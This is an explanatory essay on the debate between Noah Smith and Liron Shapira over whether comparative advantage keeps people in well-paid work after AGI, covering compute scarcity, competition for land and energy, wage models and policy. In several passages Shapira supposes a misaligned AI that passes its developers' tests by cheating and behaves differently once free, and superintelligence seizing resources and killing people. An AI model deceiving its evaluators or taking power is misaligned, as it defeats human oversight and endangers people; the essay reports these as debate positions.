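# Liron Shapira's reply to the argument that comparative advantage will keep people employed after AGI

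## Noah Smith's argument that people keep their jobs

Economists first used comparative advantage to explain international trade, including why a country can gain by importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself. The idea is now central to a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that does every kind of paid work better than people do. Many technologists expect human labor to lose most of its market value if developers build AGI. Some economists disagree, arguing that a worker can be worse than the competition at everything and still earn a good living.

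Noah Smith is an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on 17 March 2024, Smith (2024) argued that most people could keep well-paid work, much of it similar to what they do now, even if AI outperforms them at all of it. Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, he predicts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in every field) will arrive soon and will probably drive humanity extinct. The two have since argued about jobs on the podcast. Introducing Smith on a later episode, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira said the newsletter had 441,000 subscribers and summarized their disagreement by saying that Smith expects plentiful, high-paying jobs alongside vastly superhuman AI, while Shapira does not.

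Smith supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI is better than people at every conceivable task. He mentions that, after inflation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, and that new occupations such as digital media marketing appeared faster than machines removed old ones. But in the past people always kept some tasks that they did better than machines, so that history doesn't cover the case he supposes. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* considers an easier case, radiology, where algorithms have surpassed people at reading chest X-rays but a radiologist still talks to the patient, coordinates with other clinicians and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. Smith's argument has to hold even if AI does all of those things better too.

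### The investor and his secretary

His first example is a venture capitalist, Marc, who types almost inhumanly fast. Marc has an absolute advantage over his secretary in both typing and investing, meaning he is better at each. (Smith also calls this "competitive advantage.") Marc hires the secretary anyway, because every hour he spent typing would leave him one less hour for making deals. The value of those lost deals is the opportunity cost of his typing. In general, opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same time or resource.

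The secretary gives up very little by typing, because he has no lucrative deals to neglect. He therefore has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that his opportunity cost is lower than Marc's, even though he types worse. Smith took the example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, and Mankiw took it from Paul Samuelson.

Smith adds that everyone has a comparative advantage in something, because it depends on ratios. If Marc gives up more deals per letter than the secretary does, then the secretary must give up more letters per deal than Marc does, so each has the lower opportunity cost in one of the two tasks. This is true even of someone who is bad at everything. Two people whose ratios matched exactly would be an exception.

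The secretary keeps the job, though, because there is only one Marc. If Marc could copy himself for less than a secretary's salary, a copy would do the typing. Smith calls the limit on Marc's time a "producer-specific constraint", and his case for human employment depends on AI having a similar limit.

### The human doctor's appointment

Smith argues that compute, the computing power needed to run AI, is an AI-specific constraint, meaning that it limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Every use of AI takes some compute, and the world has a finite amount of it at any moment, but human brains and muscles use none. Energy is not an AI-specific constraint, because people need it too.

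Smith gives a numerical example in the second half of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In it, one gigaflop of compute yields $1,000 of value when an AI doctor uses it for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor yields $200 in the same hour. A gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations, but here it stands for any fixed amount of computing power. The AI is the more productive doctor, but the same gigaflop would yield $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment therefore brings in $1,000 and gives up $2,000, for a net loss of $1,000.

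Smith does not put a figure on the human doctor's alternatives; he supposes only that they are worth much less than her medical work. Suppose she would produce $50 an hour as an engineer. If the AI takes the appointment and she does the engineering, they produce $1,050 an hour together. If they swap, they produce $2,200. She gets the appointment even though the AI is five times better as a doctor, because the AI would give up two dollars of engineering for each dollar of medical care, while she gives up only 25 cents.

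The result depends on how scarce compute is. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #56*, a weekly newsletter on AI, accepted the logic. He wrote that if the world has too little compute for all the engineering that people want, a gigaflop will sell for a little under $2,000, engineering will absorb all of it, and people will go on being doctors. In Smith's example, a patient gets $1,000 of value from the AI doctor and $200 from the human one, so the patient will pick the human only if the human charges at least $800 less. When a gigaflop costs $900, the human doctor's fee has to stay below $100. At $800, the human doctor cannot charge anything. Mowshowitz put the real price of a gigaflop in 2024 at about three cents. Smith's gigaflop is a stand-in, so the exact gap means little, but his example describes a world in which compute is very expensive relative to what a person can produce.

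### Why Smith thinks cheap AI changes nothing

Technologists often told Smith that he didn't understand how cheap compute would become. One commenter, Johannes Hoefler, suggested that AI would get cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had, and asked what would remain of the argument once AI was abundant. Smith replied in an update to the post that comparative advantage still matters however abundant AI becomes. He argued that more AI produces more value, so society grows richer and spends more on the most productive uses of AI, which raises what people will pay for compute for those uses. This raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything less productive. The cost of running an AI for an hour can fall almost to zero while the amount it could have earned elsewhere in that hour keeps rising.

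It is hard to dispute that, as long as compute is finite, using it for one job means not using it for another. It is much less clear that the other job must be valuable enough for employers to pay a person to do the first. Companies will keep building compute as long as each new unit sells for more than it costs to make, and each addition will go to a slightly less valuable job than the one before. Over time, the price of compute therefore depends on the cost of making more of it as well as on customers' wealth.

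Mowshowitz wrote that opportunity costs exist when the limit on supply binds in practice, and he saw little reason to expect that it would. Chips and algorithms become more efficient every year, and in the future Smith imagines, AI could do that engineering itself, at a large profit to its owners. Smith's mechanism can keep compute expensive if demand grows faster than supply. If supply keeps up, the human doctor's fee falls along with the price of compute, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

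### Why the jobs might pay well

Comparative advantage determines who does which job but not what the job pays, so Smith uses economic growth to argue that the jobs will be "high-paying". If AI expands the economy by 10% or 20% a year, he reasons, society will soon be fabulously wealthy. If output per person reaches $10 million in 2024 dollars, rich customers will readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Starting from about $85,000, roughly the American level in 2024, output per person would take some 50 years to reach $10 million at 10% annual growth and about 26 years at 20%.

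A hairdresser who gave 1,500 of those haircuts a year would take in $450,000. That is a very high income by present standards, but less than a twentieth of the average output per person in the society Smith describes. His claim is therefore about what workers could afford, and their share of total output could still be small. Whether $450,000 would buy a comfortable life depends on what food, housing and electricity cost by then.

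Smith illustrates the good outcome for workers with a tweet by Shapira, commenting only that the worker might be a hairdresser or a bricklayer instead of a doctor. Shapira had not yet started his podcast, Doom Debates, which he says in *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* began about six months after an interview he gave in December 2023. Mowshowitz quoted the same passage of Smith's post and replied that the outcome was possible in theory, but only if compute were so expensive that most people could not afford a phone or a computer.

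### Horses, energy and governments

Smith acknowledges that "possible" does not mean "guaranteed". The strongest counterexample he finds is the horse, which comes from a list of the limitations of comparative advantage that the economist Tyler Cowen published in 2013. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles became available.

Smith attributes the collapse to competition for scarce resources. Feed was a minor factor because calories were getting cheaper, but horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time and effort to raise and look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and effort earned more elsewhere, so owners sent their horses to the glue factory.

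Smith thinks energy is the resource people need to worry about. AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until most people cannot afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or even food. If turning energy into compute were easy, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. Smith gives two precedents in which markets moved a local necessity to richer buyers far away. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, and households in the area sometimes go short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

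This is a large concession, because it means that comparative advantage protects human workers only while the limit holding AI back is one that people do not share. Smith gives two reasons why he does not expect mass hunger.

One is politics. Smith expects most governments to step in if human lives are at stake, either by limiting how much energy and other resources AI can use or by taxing its owners. He can imagine a few owners overthrowing governments with armies of robots, but considers it unlikely. Soon afterwards, in an email to a New York Times columnist that Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #57*, he wrote that a single cap on the fraction of energy going to data centers would be enough to protect human jobs, without separate rules for each occupation. Mowshowitz agreed in principle, but objected that the cap would have to apply worldwide and would keep compute orders of magnitude more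 expensive than it was. He thought it would be easier to stop anyone from training an AGI. In the bad case, then, Smith's forecast about wages depends on what governments manage to enforce.

His other reason is that governments may never need to act, because chip-making requires more than energy. He cites Rock's Law, the rule of thumb that the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the long run, so he infers that the rising cost comes from other bottlenecks. Unlike electricity, these can't be diverted to or from household consumption. If they, rather than energy, limit compute, AI can be scarce while energy stays affordable, and comparative advantage can support high wages without help from the state.

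The inference is weaker than it looks, because Rock's Law describes the price of a factory, and newer factories make chips that do far more computing. Factories have become more expensive for decades while each unit of compute has become cheaper. Smith's more modest point, that making chips takes more than energy, is stronger. But Rock's Law doesn't show how long the other bottlenecks would last with AI working to remove them.

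Smith warns that even if people keep their jobs, doctors and hairdressers may get a 10% raise while the owners of AI infrastructure become quadrillionaires. He also warns that comparative advantage may shift faster than people can retrain. For example, AI could take over medicine for ten years and then the work could return to people when the opportunity cost of compute rose again, but medical schools would have declined by then.

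Smith also worries that AI might come to own its own means of production. His argument assumes that people own the AI and collect the profits, which they can then spend on haircuts and appointments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, attacked the argument on this point. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, he called Smith's reasoning "locally valid as a matter of economics", but said the regulation people would need is a ban on creating superintelligence, since a superintelligence could just kill them illegally.

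## Liron Shapira's reply: people and AI need the same resources

Smith and Shapira argued about jobs near the end of a two-hour episode, *Noah Smith vs. Liron Shapira*, which Doom Debates released on 5 January 2026. Shapira later said the conversation took place in December 2025. They spent the first 80 minutes mostly on whether AI would kill people, and disagreed about whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would make itself good, or at least harmless. Smith put his P(doom) at 0.1%. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but Smith's figure was for total extinction.

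The part on jobs begins at 1:21:18. Its chapters cover comparative advantage, wealth distribution and "robot lords", supply curves and resource constraints, and a policy of reserving resources for people. The chapter on supply curves is the longest, at nine minutes. The episode's description does not record who argued what, so readers can reconstruct Shapira's objection only from the chapter titles and his statements elsewhere, and the answers to it only from Smith's writing.

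The titles return to a danger Smith had conceded in 2024, that AI's owners might outbid people for resources that both people and AI need. Smith thought governments or chip shortages would probably prevent this bad case. Shapira objects that it would normally happen once AI is good enough.

### How AI could price people out

The objection starts from people's upkeep, the market price of the food, energy, land and goods a person needs to live and work. Even a doctor who uses no computing power needs food and housing.

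The next premise is that AI can turn those resources into more valuable output than people can. That depends on AI's energy efficiency as well as its intelligence. At a live debate in Berkeley in June 2026, an audience member suggested that godlike AI might need more power than the Earth has available. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on only 20 watts and that AI would eventually become more efficient than that, just as a solar panel captures sunlight better than a leaf does. He was arguing about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but the comparison also applies to jobs. A person needs roughly 100 watts in food alone, plus energy for housing, heating and transport. An AI that only matched the brain's efficiency could therefore do the same work with far less energy than it takes to support a person.

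If AI's owners can earn more from an acre or a kilowatt-hour than a person can, they can also pay more for it. Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this argument to Smith by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman (2024) wrote that someone could reprogram a farm robot to clear land for a chip factory, or turn farmland into a solar farm. The materials that maintain houses could go into robots, and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction. Newman thought it shortsighted to support "a population of inefficient human workers" when the same resources could produce more compute. In a comment on Second Thoughts, he wrote that people would quickly be unable to afford any finite resource that AI also needs. He reported that he and Smith had come to "a meeting of the minds".

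Newman's examples weaken Smith's defense, which relies on chips being scarce. Scarce chips are expensive, which gives companies a reason to buy land and power for new chip factories. A shortage can therefore increase competition for resources people need to live, unless something other than land and power delays the factories.

On this argument, a person can have a comparative advantage and still earn less than it costs to live. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labor. A commenter on another post there, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argued that in practice it would make more sense to get rid of the people and use the resources that had sustained them to produce more AI labor.

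Another commenter there doubted that AI would ever replace people completely. Chess engines play far better than the best humans and cost much less to run, yet professional players still have jobs. The reply was that this only expresses doubt about how general AI will become. But chess also shows that customers sometimes pay for human involvement itself, since spectators want to watch people compete. If enough rich customers value that involvement in a doctor or hairdresser, human work could become more valuable than anything AI could do with the same resources. Smith's $300 haircut would then be possible even if chips were cheap. But if customers care only about the haircut, their wealth raises the price they will pay a robot just as much.

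### A doctor who cannot afford to work

An example, which is not Shapira's, shows how much depends on chips. Suppose a human doctor earns $200 an hour and the resources she needs cost $20 for each hour she works, leaving her $180. AI could earn $500 from the same resources, and the chips to run it are cheap and plentiful.

Any AI company that gets the resources for less than $500 makes a profit, so companies bid the price up towards $500. Once it passes $200, the doctor's wage no longer covers her upkeep. At $500, she falls $300 short for every hour she works. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and patients still value her appointments at $200, but she could be fully booked and still unable to live on what she earns.

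If chips are scarce instead and the other resources are not, AI companies compete for the chips, because they need both to earn the $500. The price of chip time can rise to about $480. At that price, no company gains by paying more than $20 for the other resources, so the doctor's upkeep stays near $20 and Smith's conclusion holds.

In the cases in between, each dollar AI companies spend on chips is one they can't bid for land and energy. If the doctor's wage stays at $200, she can cover her upkeep as long as at least $300 of the $500 goes to chips. But her wage may fall, because cheaper compute also lowers the fee a human doctor can charge, as in Mowshowitz's version of Smith's example. Cheaper chips can therefore both cut her income and raise her costs.

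Smith's original example compared two jobs that an AI could do. Once people and AI bid for the same resources, the outcome depends on how much value each can get from them. The doctor turns $20 worth of resources into $200 of medical care, while AI turns the same resources into $500 of something else. Similarly, once motor vehicles arrived, they could get more value than horses from the same resources.

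How far the price rises also depends on supply. If producers could supply any amount of energy at today's cost, they would meet demand from AI by building more power stations, and the price would stay about the same. The doctor and the AI could then both get the energy they need. Smith's observation that energy prices have changed little over the long run gives this some support. But nobody can make much more land, and new power stations and solar farms need land too.

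The first uses of AI will be the most valuable, so each further batch of resources will earn less than the one before. The price might therefore settle well below $500. But in the example, a price of $200 is enough to leave the doctor with nothing, and at a lower wage, an even lower price would have the same effect.

### Owning the land, or reserving it

The doctor is in trouble because she has to buy everything she needs with her wages. If she owned the land and energy supply that support her, she would not have to pay the higher price, and could rent out whatever she did not need. Shares in companies that own chips, land or power stations would also earn her income as AI expanded. People with enough property could therefore live well even if their labor earned almost nothing, while people with only their labor to sell could not.

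Smith accepts that ownership matters. In his emails with Newman, he wrote that "ideally we'd just distribute ownership of the fruits of AI production". In *Should robots take our jobs?*, a debate with the writer Brian Merchant, he said society needs institutions that spread the wealth from automation widely, as welfare states did in the industrial age. He also thought robots were unlikely to take every job. Distributing ownership would deal with the upkeep problem, but people would live on dividends or rent, and the wages that *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* set out to defend would matter much less.

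Reserving resources for people would protect wages more directly. The January debate has a chapter on this policy, which corresponds to the cap on data centers' energy that Smith proposed in 2024. In the example, a law that kept AI companies from buying the doctor's $20 worth of resources would have the same effect as a chip shortage. She could still afford to live and keep practicing medicine.

However, the policy would cost society $300 each time resources that could produce $500 of output for AI's owners supported $200 of human work instead. A rich society might gladly pay that. But if AI improved until it could produce $5,000 of output from the same resources, the cost would rise to $4,800. The owners would then have far more to gain by changing or evading the law, so the protection would have to become stronger as AI became more productive.

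Peter, an audience member at the June debate, gave as an example of a lasting reserve the forests that loggers leave standing because spotted owls live there, even though the timber is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought superintelligence would value people similarly. Shapira accepted that some AIs might want to preserve a habitat for humanity, and that one of them might even negotiate with the others to set aside a couple of planets. But he expected those AIs to be at a competitive disadvantage.

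Shapira draws on the economist Robin Hanson's idea of the "dream time", a period when living things have more resources than they need because their numbers have not yet grown to use them all. He thinks self-replicating AI will end this period. An AI that leaves land to people will have fewer resources to grow with than one that takes everything, so over time the second kind will control more of the world. He compares people to ants, which humans mostly ignore until they become "squatters on prime real estate".

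This is the closest Shapira's June remarks come to the objection about upkeep, although they do not involve wages or prices. Both arguments rely on the fact that AI could do more with the resources people use, so leaving those resources to people means giving up that extra output. The owl reserves last because one government can enforce the same rule on every logger. Smith's cap would need governments that can enforce it on every owner of AI, but Shapira describes a world in which nobody can. He allowed for an exception if an AI with the goal of protecting people took an early lead and captured enough resources, but he was skeptical that this would happen.

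### Why Shapira expects worse than low wages

Shapira's main worry is that there will be no people left to employ. In a 2026 interview, *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, he put the probability of doom at 50%. By doom he means something close to extinction. The chapter on his worldview in another interview, *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, describes it as a 50% chance of "AI annihilation". Smith's figure in their debate was 0.1%. Shapira is more hopeful about the years before superintelligence, and describes his forecast for them as techno-optimist.

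The computer scientist Moshe Vardi thinks AI will take people's jobs but spare their lives. Shapira wrote in his introduction to their conversation, *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, that he thinks AIs will "just kill us for real". He expects developers to fail to align the first superintelligences, that is, to make them reliably do what people want. In June he compared such an AI to a student who gets top marks by cheating, saying it would pass its developers' tests but do something else once it was free.

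If that happens, owning land or shares will not help. The owner in the doctor example can collect rent only if AI companies respect property rights or a government makes them. Shapira said resources would be available to a superintelligence that knew how to seize them. Such an AI would not need to outbid the doctor for her land.

In March 2026, Smith recalled thinking that superintelligence was unlikely to kill people because it had "so little reason" to do so. But if energy and land became scarce enough for AI to price people out of them, it could have a reason to kill them for the resources they use. The scarcity Shapira expects would therefore threaten both jobs and survival, while abundance would support Smith's view of both. Scarcity alone would not make AI kill anyone, since AI would also have to lack any regard for people and be able to act without anyone stopping it.

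Shapira also believes that people would be in danger even if developers solved the alignment problem. At the June debate he claimed that "even with aligned superintelligence, the equilibrium is lethal". By "aligned" he meant that each AI does what its owner wants. He assumed that there would be at least five centers of power, and possibly 5,000. None would have a decisive advantage, so all of them would race for more intelligence and power.

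Shapira compared this to a nuclear arms race in which dozens of countries are adding weapons and nobody knows how many the others have. If one country is about to complete a shield against attack, its rivals may decide to strike while they still can. He expects a war between superhuman AIs to start similarly and to wipe out humanity in the process.

Competition for resources plays only a small part in this claim. It helps explain why the rivals race, since more data centers would give them more power, but people die because of the war, not because they cannot afford food. Shapira made his argument about the "dream time" a few minutes earlier, while defending his separate claim that developers will not align the first superintelligences. The lethal equilibrium is therefore weak support for the objection about upkeep. AI's owners could price workers out of land and energy without a war, and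 rival AIs could go to war while land and energy were still cheap. War would undermine Smith's argument in a different way, because comparative advantage helps people only if they can keep trading.

Shapira thought the war might be avoided if one AI got far enough ahead to stop the others, or if the rivals were all intelligent enough to foresee the destruction and agree to divide up resources instead. Several audience members thought the first was most likely, because a leading company's AI could use a lead of even a month or two to keep the peace. Shapira said he tended to expect rapid self-improvement, but he did not think it obvious that the leader would pull away, since rivals might still be able to disrupt it. Smith told Shapira in March that he expects many godlike AIs, not one, so he is less likely to rely on a single peacekeeper.

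## Where the exchange was left and what still divides them

Shapira and Smith never settled their argument about jobs. When Smith returned to Doom Debates on 17 March 2026, Shapira only briefly mentioned the question of whether people would keep good jobs. "Noah says yes. I said no," he said, before turning to Smith's P(doom), which had risen to about 10%.

Smith's new figure is for extinction or the collapse of civilization. He had previously put extinction at 0.1%, and said his figure for collapse might have been 1%. His new worry was bioterrorism. In his main scenario, an angry teenager tells AI agents to design a deadlier version of the COVID virus and order it from a laboratory. Smith had noticed that agents could work alone for long periods without straying from their instructions, which would make them useful to a murderer. He still thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to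 kill people of its own accord. Shapira's figure was still about 50%. In December, Smith and Naam still called the danger from engineered pathogens the most pressing issue facing humanity in *AI biosecurity* (2026).

### What Smith's repost concedes

Around the spring of 2026, Smith reposted his March 2024 article *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* with a new introduction. He wrote that most readers thought he had promised people good jobs however capable AI became. He had only said that people might keep good jobs, and that one reason would be a limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as scarce compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use. The economic danger, he wrote, is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy". Readers could therefore take his post as a case for limiting data centers, though perhaps not with a hard cap like the one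 Senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

This concedes Shapira's point about how AI could ruin workers. If AI's owners can buy as much land and energy as they like, comparative advantage will not keep people fed. Smith had already agreed to this in March 2024, at the end of his emails with Newman in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman proposed that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited AI, that they would not need work if governments shared out the wealth, and that many would otherwise become destitute. "Sounds right to me!" Smith replied, adding that the bad case also requires AI to replace human skills across the board.

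Shapira and Smith still disagree about how likely the bad case is. Shapira expects it by default, while Smith thinks chip shortages or laws can prevent it. In his new introduction, Smith relies more on laws than he did in the original, but he also reprinted his argument that governments might not need to help.

### Chips, or land and energy

Recent shortages give Smith some support. Demand from AI data centers made memory chips scarce in 2026, which raised phone prices.

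The memory shortage is weak evidence for Shapira's prediction that AI companies will outbid everyone else, even if phone buyers are the first to lose out. Phones and data centers use the same component, and a factory that switches from making memory for one to making it for the other doesn't reduce the food supply. People can also put off buying a phone for much longer than they can go without food. The shortage even fits Smith's good case, because AI companies can't spend the same money on both memory and farmland. Shapira would have better evidence if data centers raised the price of electricity, water or farmland faster than wages rose.

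The cost of a data center supports the same conclusion, at least for now. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) cites an estimate of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt center, most of it for hardware and software. At full power, the center would use about $140 million of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If its owners spread the construction cost over five years, electricity would make up about 8% of the total. Owners are therefore spending on chips much of the money they could otherwise use to bid for energy. But if the price of electricity tripled, the center's total costs would rise by only 16%, so its owners could tolerate the higher price much more easily than most households could.

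The world's computing capacity is also small compared with that of the human workforce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and matching eight billion would take at least 80,000 times as much compute. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s, and at that pace, reaching that level would take another 26 to 37 years. This shows how compute could remain scarce for years after the first AGI, but it is not a forecast, because an AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

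The case for Shapira is that companies can build more chips but not more land. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call chips and the factories that make them "clearly reproducible", unlike land, minerals and sunlight. In their model, compute earns very high returns when AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks. Investors then build more of it until it earns no more than other capital, though Korinek and Suh add that this may take a long time. Newman made a similar point to Smith in 2024, saying that even if the newest chip factories became too expensive, companies would keep building the previous generation. Smith answered, "Yep." A chip shortage may therefore protect workers for a while, but it also gives companies a reason to build more chips.

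Krugman thinks AI already competes with workers for investment, because spending on data centers has reduced other investment. He calculates that $8 billion would support more than 10,000 jobs in the rest of the economy but only around 100 in a data center. That could hold wages down, though this is much less severe than people being unable to afford food.

### Would wages cover upkeep?

Charles Dillon argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that comparative advantage does not set pay. He pointed out that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something. He thinks comparative advantage almost always applies, even with AGI, but that wages could still fall to zero.

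Hendrickson (2026), on the other side of the debate, gives an example in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* in which Betty can grow ten carrots or five bananas, while Adam can grow eight carrots or two bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows and Adam gives up only a quarter, so Adam has a comparative advantage in carrots. The example works because Betty's time is limited. If she could copy herself, and each plot of land yielded ten carrots to her and eight to Adam, she could pay more for Adam's plot than he could earn by farming it. Adam would then have nowhere to grow carrots, even though he would still have a comparative advantage in them.

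Economic models can give more detail on what people would earn. Korinek and Suh divide human work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computation they take. Machines can do every task below a certain level of computation, which rises exponentially. Because the tasks complement one another, cheap machine work at first makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and wages rise. Eventually too few of those tasks remain to occupy everyone, and people have to compete with machines. Total output is then A × (K + L), where K is capital, L is labor and A is technology. One more worker adds only A, however many machines there are, so the wage falls to A.

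In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Their starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.40 units of output, which falls to 0.50, a drop of 64%. The same drop would reduce a $60,000 salary to about $21,000. That might cover a frugal person's upkeep at today's prices, but the model does not include upkeep.

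The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh give this resource a tenth of total income and assume that machines never take over every task. Wages still peak after about ten years, and by year 25 a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital. With the paper's main parameters, the wage eventually settles at 0.14 instead of 0.50. But if AI also automates research, technology improves so quickly that wages can recover and keep rising. Korinek and Suh do not model the two effects together, but they expect scarce resources to eventually slow both research and production.

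Smith recommended this paper in an update to his original post. He accepted that its bad scenario involves "a big partial collapse" of wages, but stressed that people never become obsolete, which is a much weaker claim than the one in his title.

Workers fare better in Restrepo's model. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. No employer would pay a person more than it costs to do the same work with compute, so wages settle at or below that cost. Labor's share of income falls towards zero as compute grows, but total wages end up no lower than before AGI. To prove that total wages don't fall, Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, their move would increase total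 output. No such gain is possible in an efficient economy, so they must already have been earning at least their old wages.

Restrepo says the proof fails if production depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. This is essentially Shapira's objection. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the sum of wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land. Tenants, however, would not benefit from the higher rents.

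His upper limit on wages can also be very low. At Mowshowitz's 2024 price of three cents per gigaflop, the hardware to match one brain would cost between $300,000 and $30 million. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to about $7 to $700 an hour, before electricity. Few workers would mind a limit of $700, but many could not live on $7, and both figures fall as compute gets cheaper. The model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026) similarly ties the wages of workers whom AI can replace to the price of AI, while other workers gain.

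Economists who see the resource problem can still be optimistic about wages. Benzell and Fradkin discussed Restrepo's paper on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*. Benzell doubted that workers could always fall back on the forest for materials, because powerful AI "might need that wood first". He still gave a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gave 80%. But Benzell thought that if AGI reduced labor's share of income, high wages would depend on people keeping some essential task that only they could do, whereas Smith's argument is supposed to work without such a task.

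Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues that AGI will not make labor worthless, relies more on history. He points out that workers have received 50–60% of total income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, which left people with money to spend on other things, and gave workers better equipment and new tasks. Tabarrok adds that less skilled workers' incomes rose even while they competed with more intelligent people, as population growth, cities and global communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of people into the same labor market. He also thinks people will fare better than horses did, because they can use new technology and will own the AI and spend its profits.

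This is good evidence that automation can raise wages for a long time, and in Korinek and Suh's model it can do so until machines can do nearly everything. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because the earlier competitors were people, who took years to grow up and had living costs, whereas a company could add AI workers as fast as it could install chips. Tabarrok himself accepts that nothing guarantees higher wages.

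Newman had asked Smith why a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would keep human workers alive when their upkeep would slow down the building of chip factories. Smith compared this scenario to a textbook case that economists can still call efficient, in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves, and he proposed a political remedy.

### Would governments protect people?

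Besides limiting data centers' electricity, Smith suggested to Newman that governments could nationalize natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does with some of its oil revenue. This would address the upkeep problem directly, because everyone's dividend would rise if AI companies drove up the price of land and energy. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares several such proposals and warns that inequality will increase by default because a few people own most capital and an even larger share of AI services.

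Democracies have some reason to adopt these policies, since most voters live on wages and a richer economy could afford to support them. Limits on AI are already a political issue. Sanders has proposed a ban on AI data centers, and the conservative outlet Townhall reported that he acknowledged it could cause a recession (Bolt 2026, *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*).

The output lost to such limits could grow steeply. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation just enough to maximize wage growth. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, and the country would lose little output at first. Eventually, though, it would give up almost all the output it could have had and fall far behind any rival that did not slow automation.

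Smith gave another reason for doubt in March. While discussing extinction, he told Shapira that policymakers never take drastic action against a danger that has not happened before, and usually wait for a small version of it. Rising electricity bills could be that warning, so his faith in governments is consistent with this view if AI's demand for energy grows gradually. His faith would be much harder to defend if the energy squeeze came within a year or two.

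In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira said he used to be more relaxed about unemployment because he expected everyone to live on a basic income that would buy more than their wages do now. He changed his mind after reading about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of society little by little as AI replaces them. Workers have power partly because others need their labor. Without that power, they would depend on institutions to keep protecting them, and Shapira doubts that institutions stay robust forever.

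None of these policies would work if AI were beyond human control, as Shapira expects superintelligence to be. Smith now expects very powerful AI to remain obedient for a long time, which would let people keep its profits. Its owners could also use it to resist anyone who tried to tax them.

### Why today's employment figures do not settle it

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment. Smith noted in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* that the employment rate of Americans of prime working age was near an all-time high. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), quoted in Asia Times, studied Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and ruled out effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But Furman (2026) wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* of difficulties in "certain pockets of the labor market". He believes about ten people with AI could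 now do most of what the 35 people at the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it.

These figures describe a world in which people are still better than AI at many things, and Smith and Shapira disagree about what happens when that is no longer true. High employment today is compatible with either view, since wages in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario rise for a while before they collapse. A closer test would be whether people in an occupation could still earn enough to pay for food, housing and energy after AI had become better at every part of their work.

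Shapira's first deadline for AI-driven unemployment was wrong. In 2023, after friends told him that their companies had laid people off because of AI, he predicted that US unemployment would rise by at least two percentage points by the middle of 2025. By then, the rate was about the same. Shapira admitted his mistake but decided to "double down" and extend the deadline by two years, while allowing that it might take as many as five.
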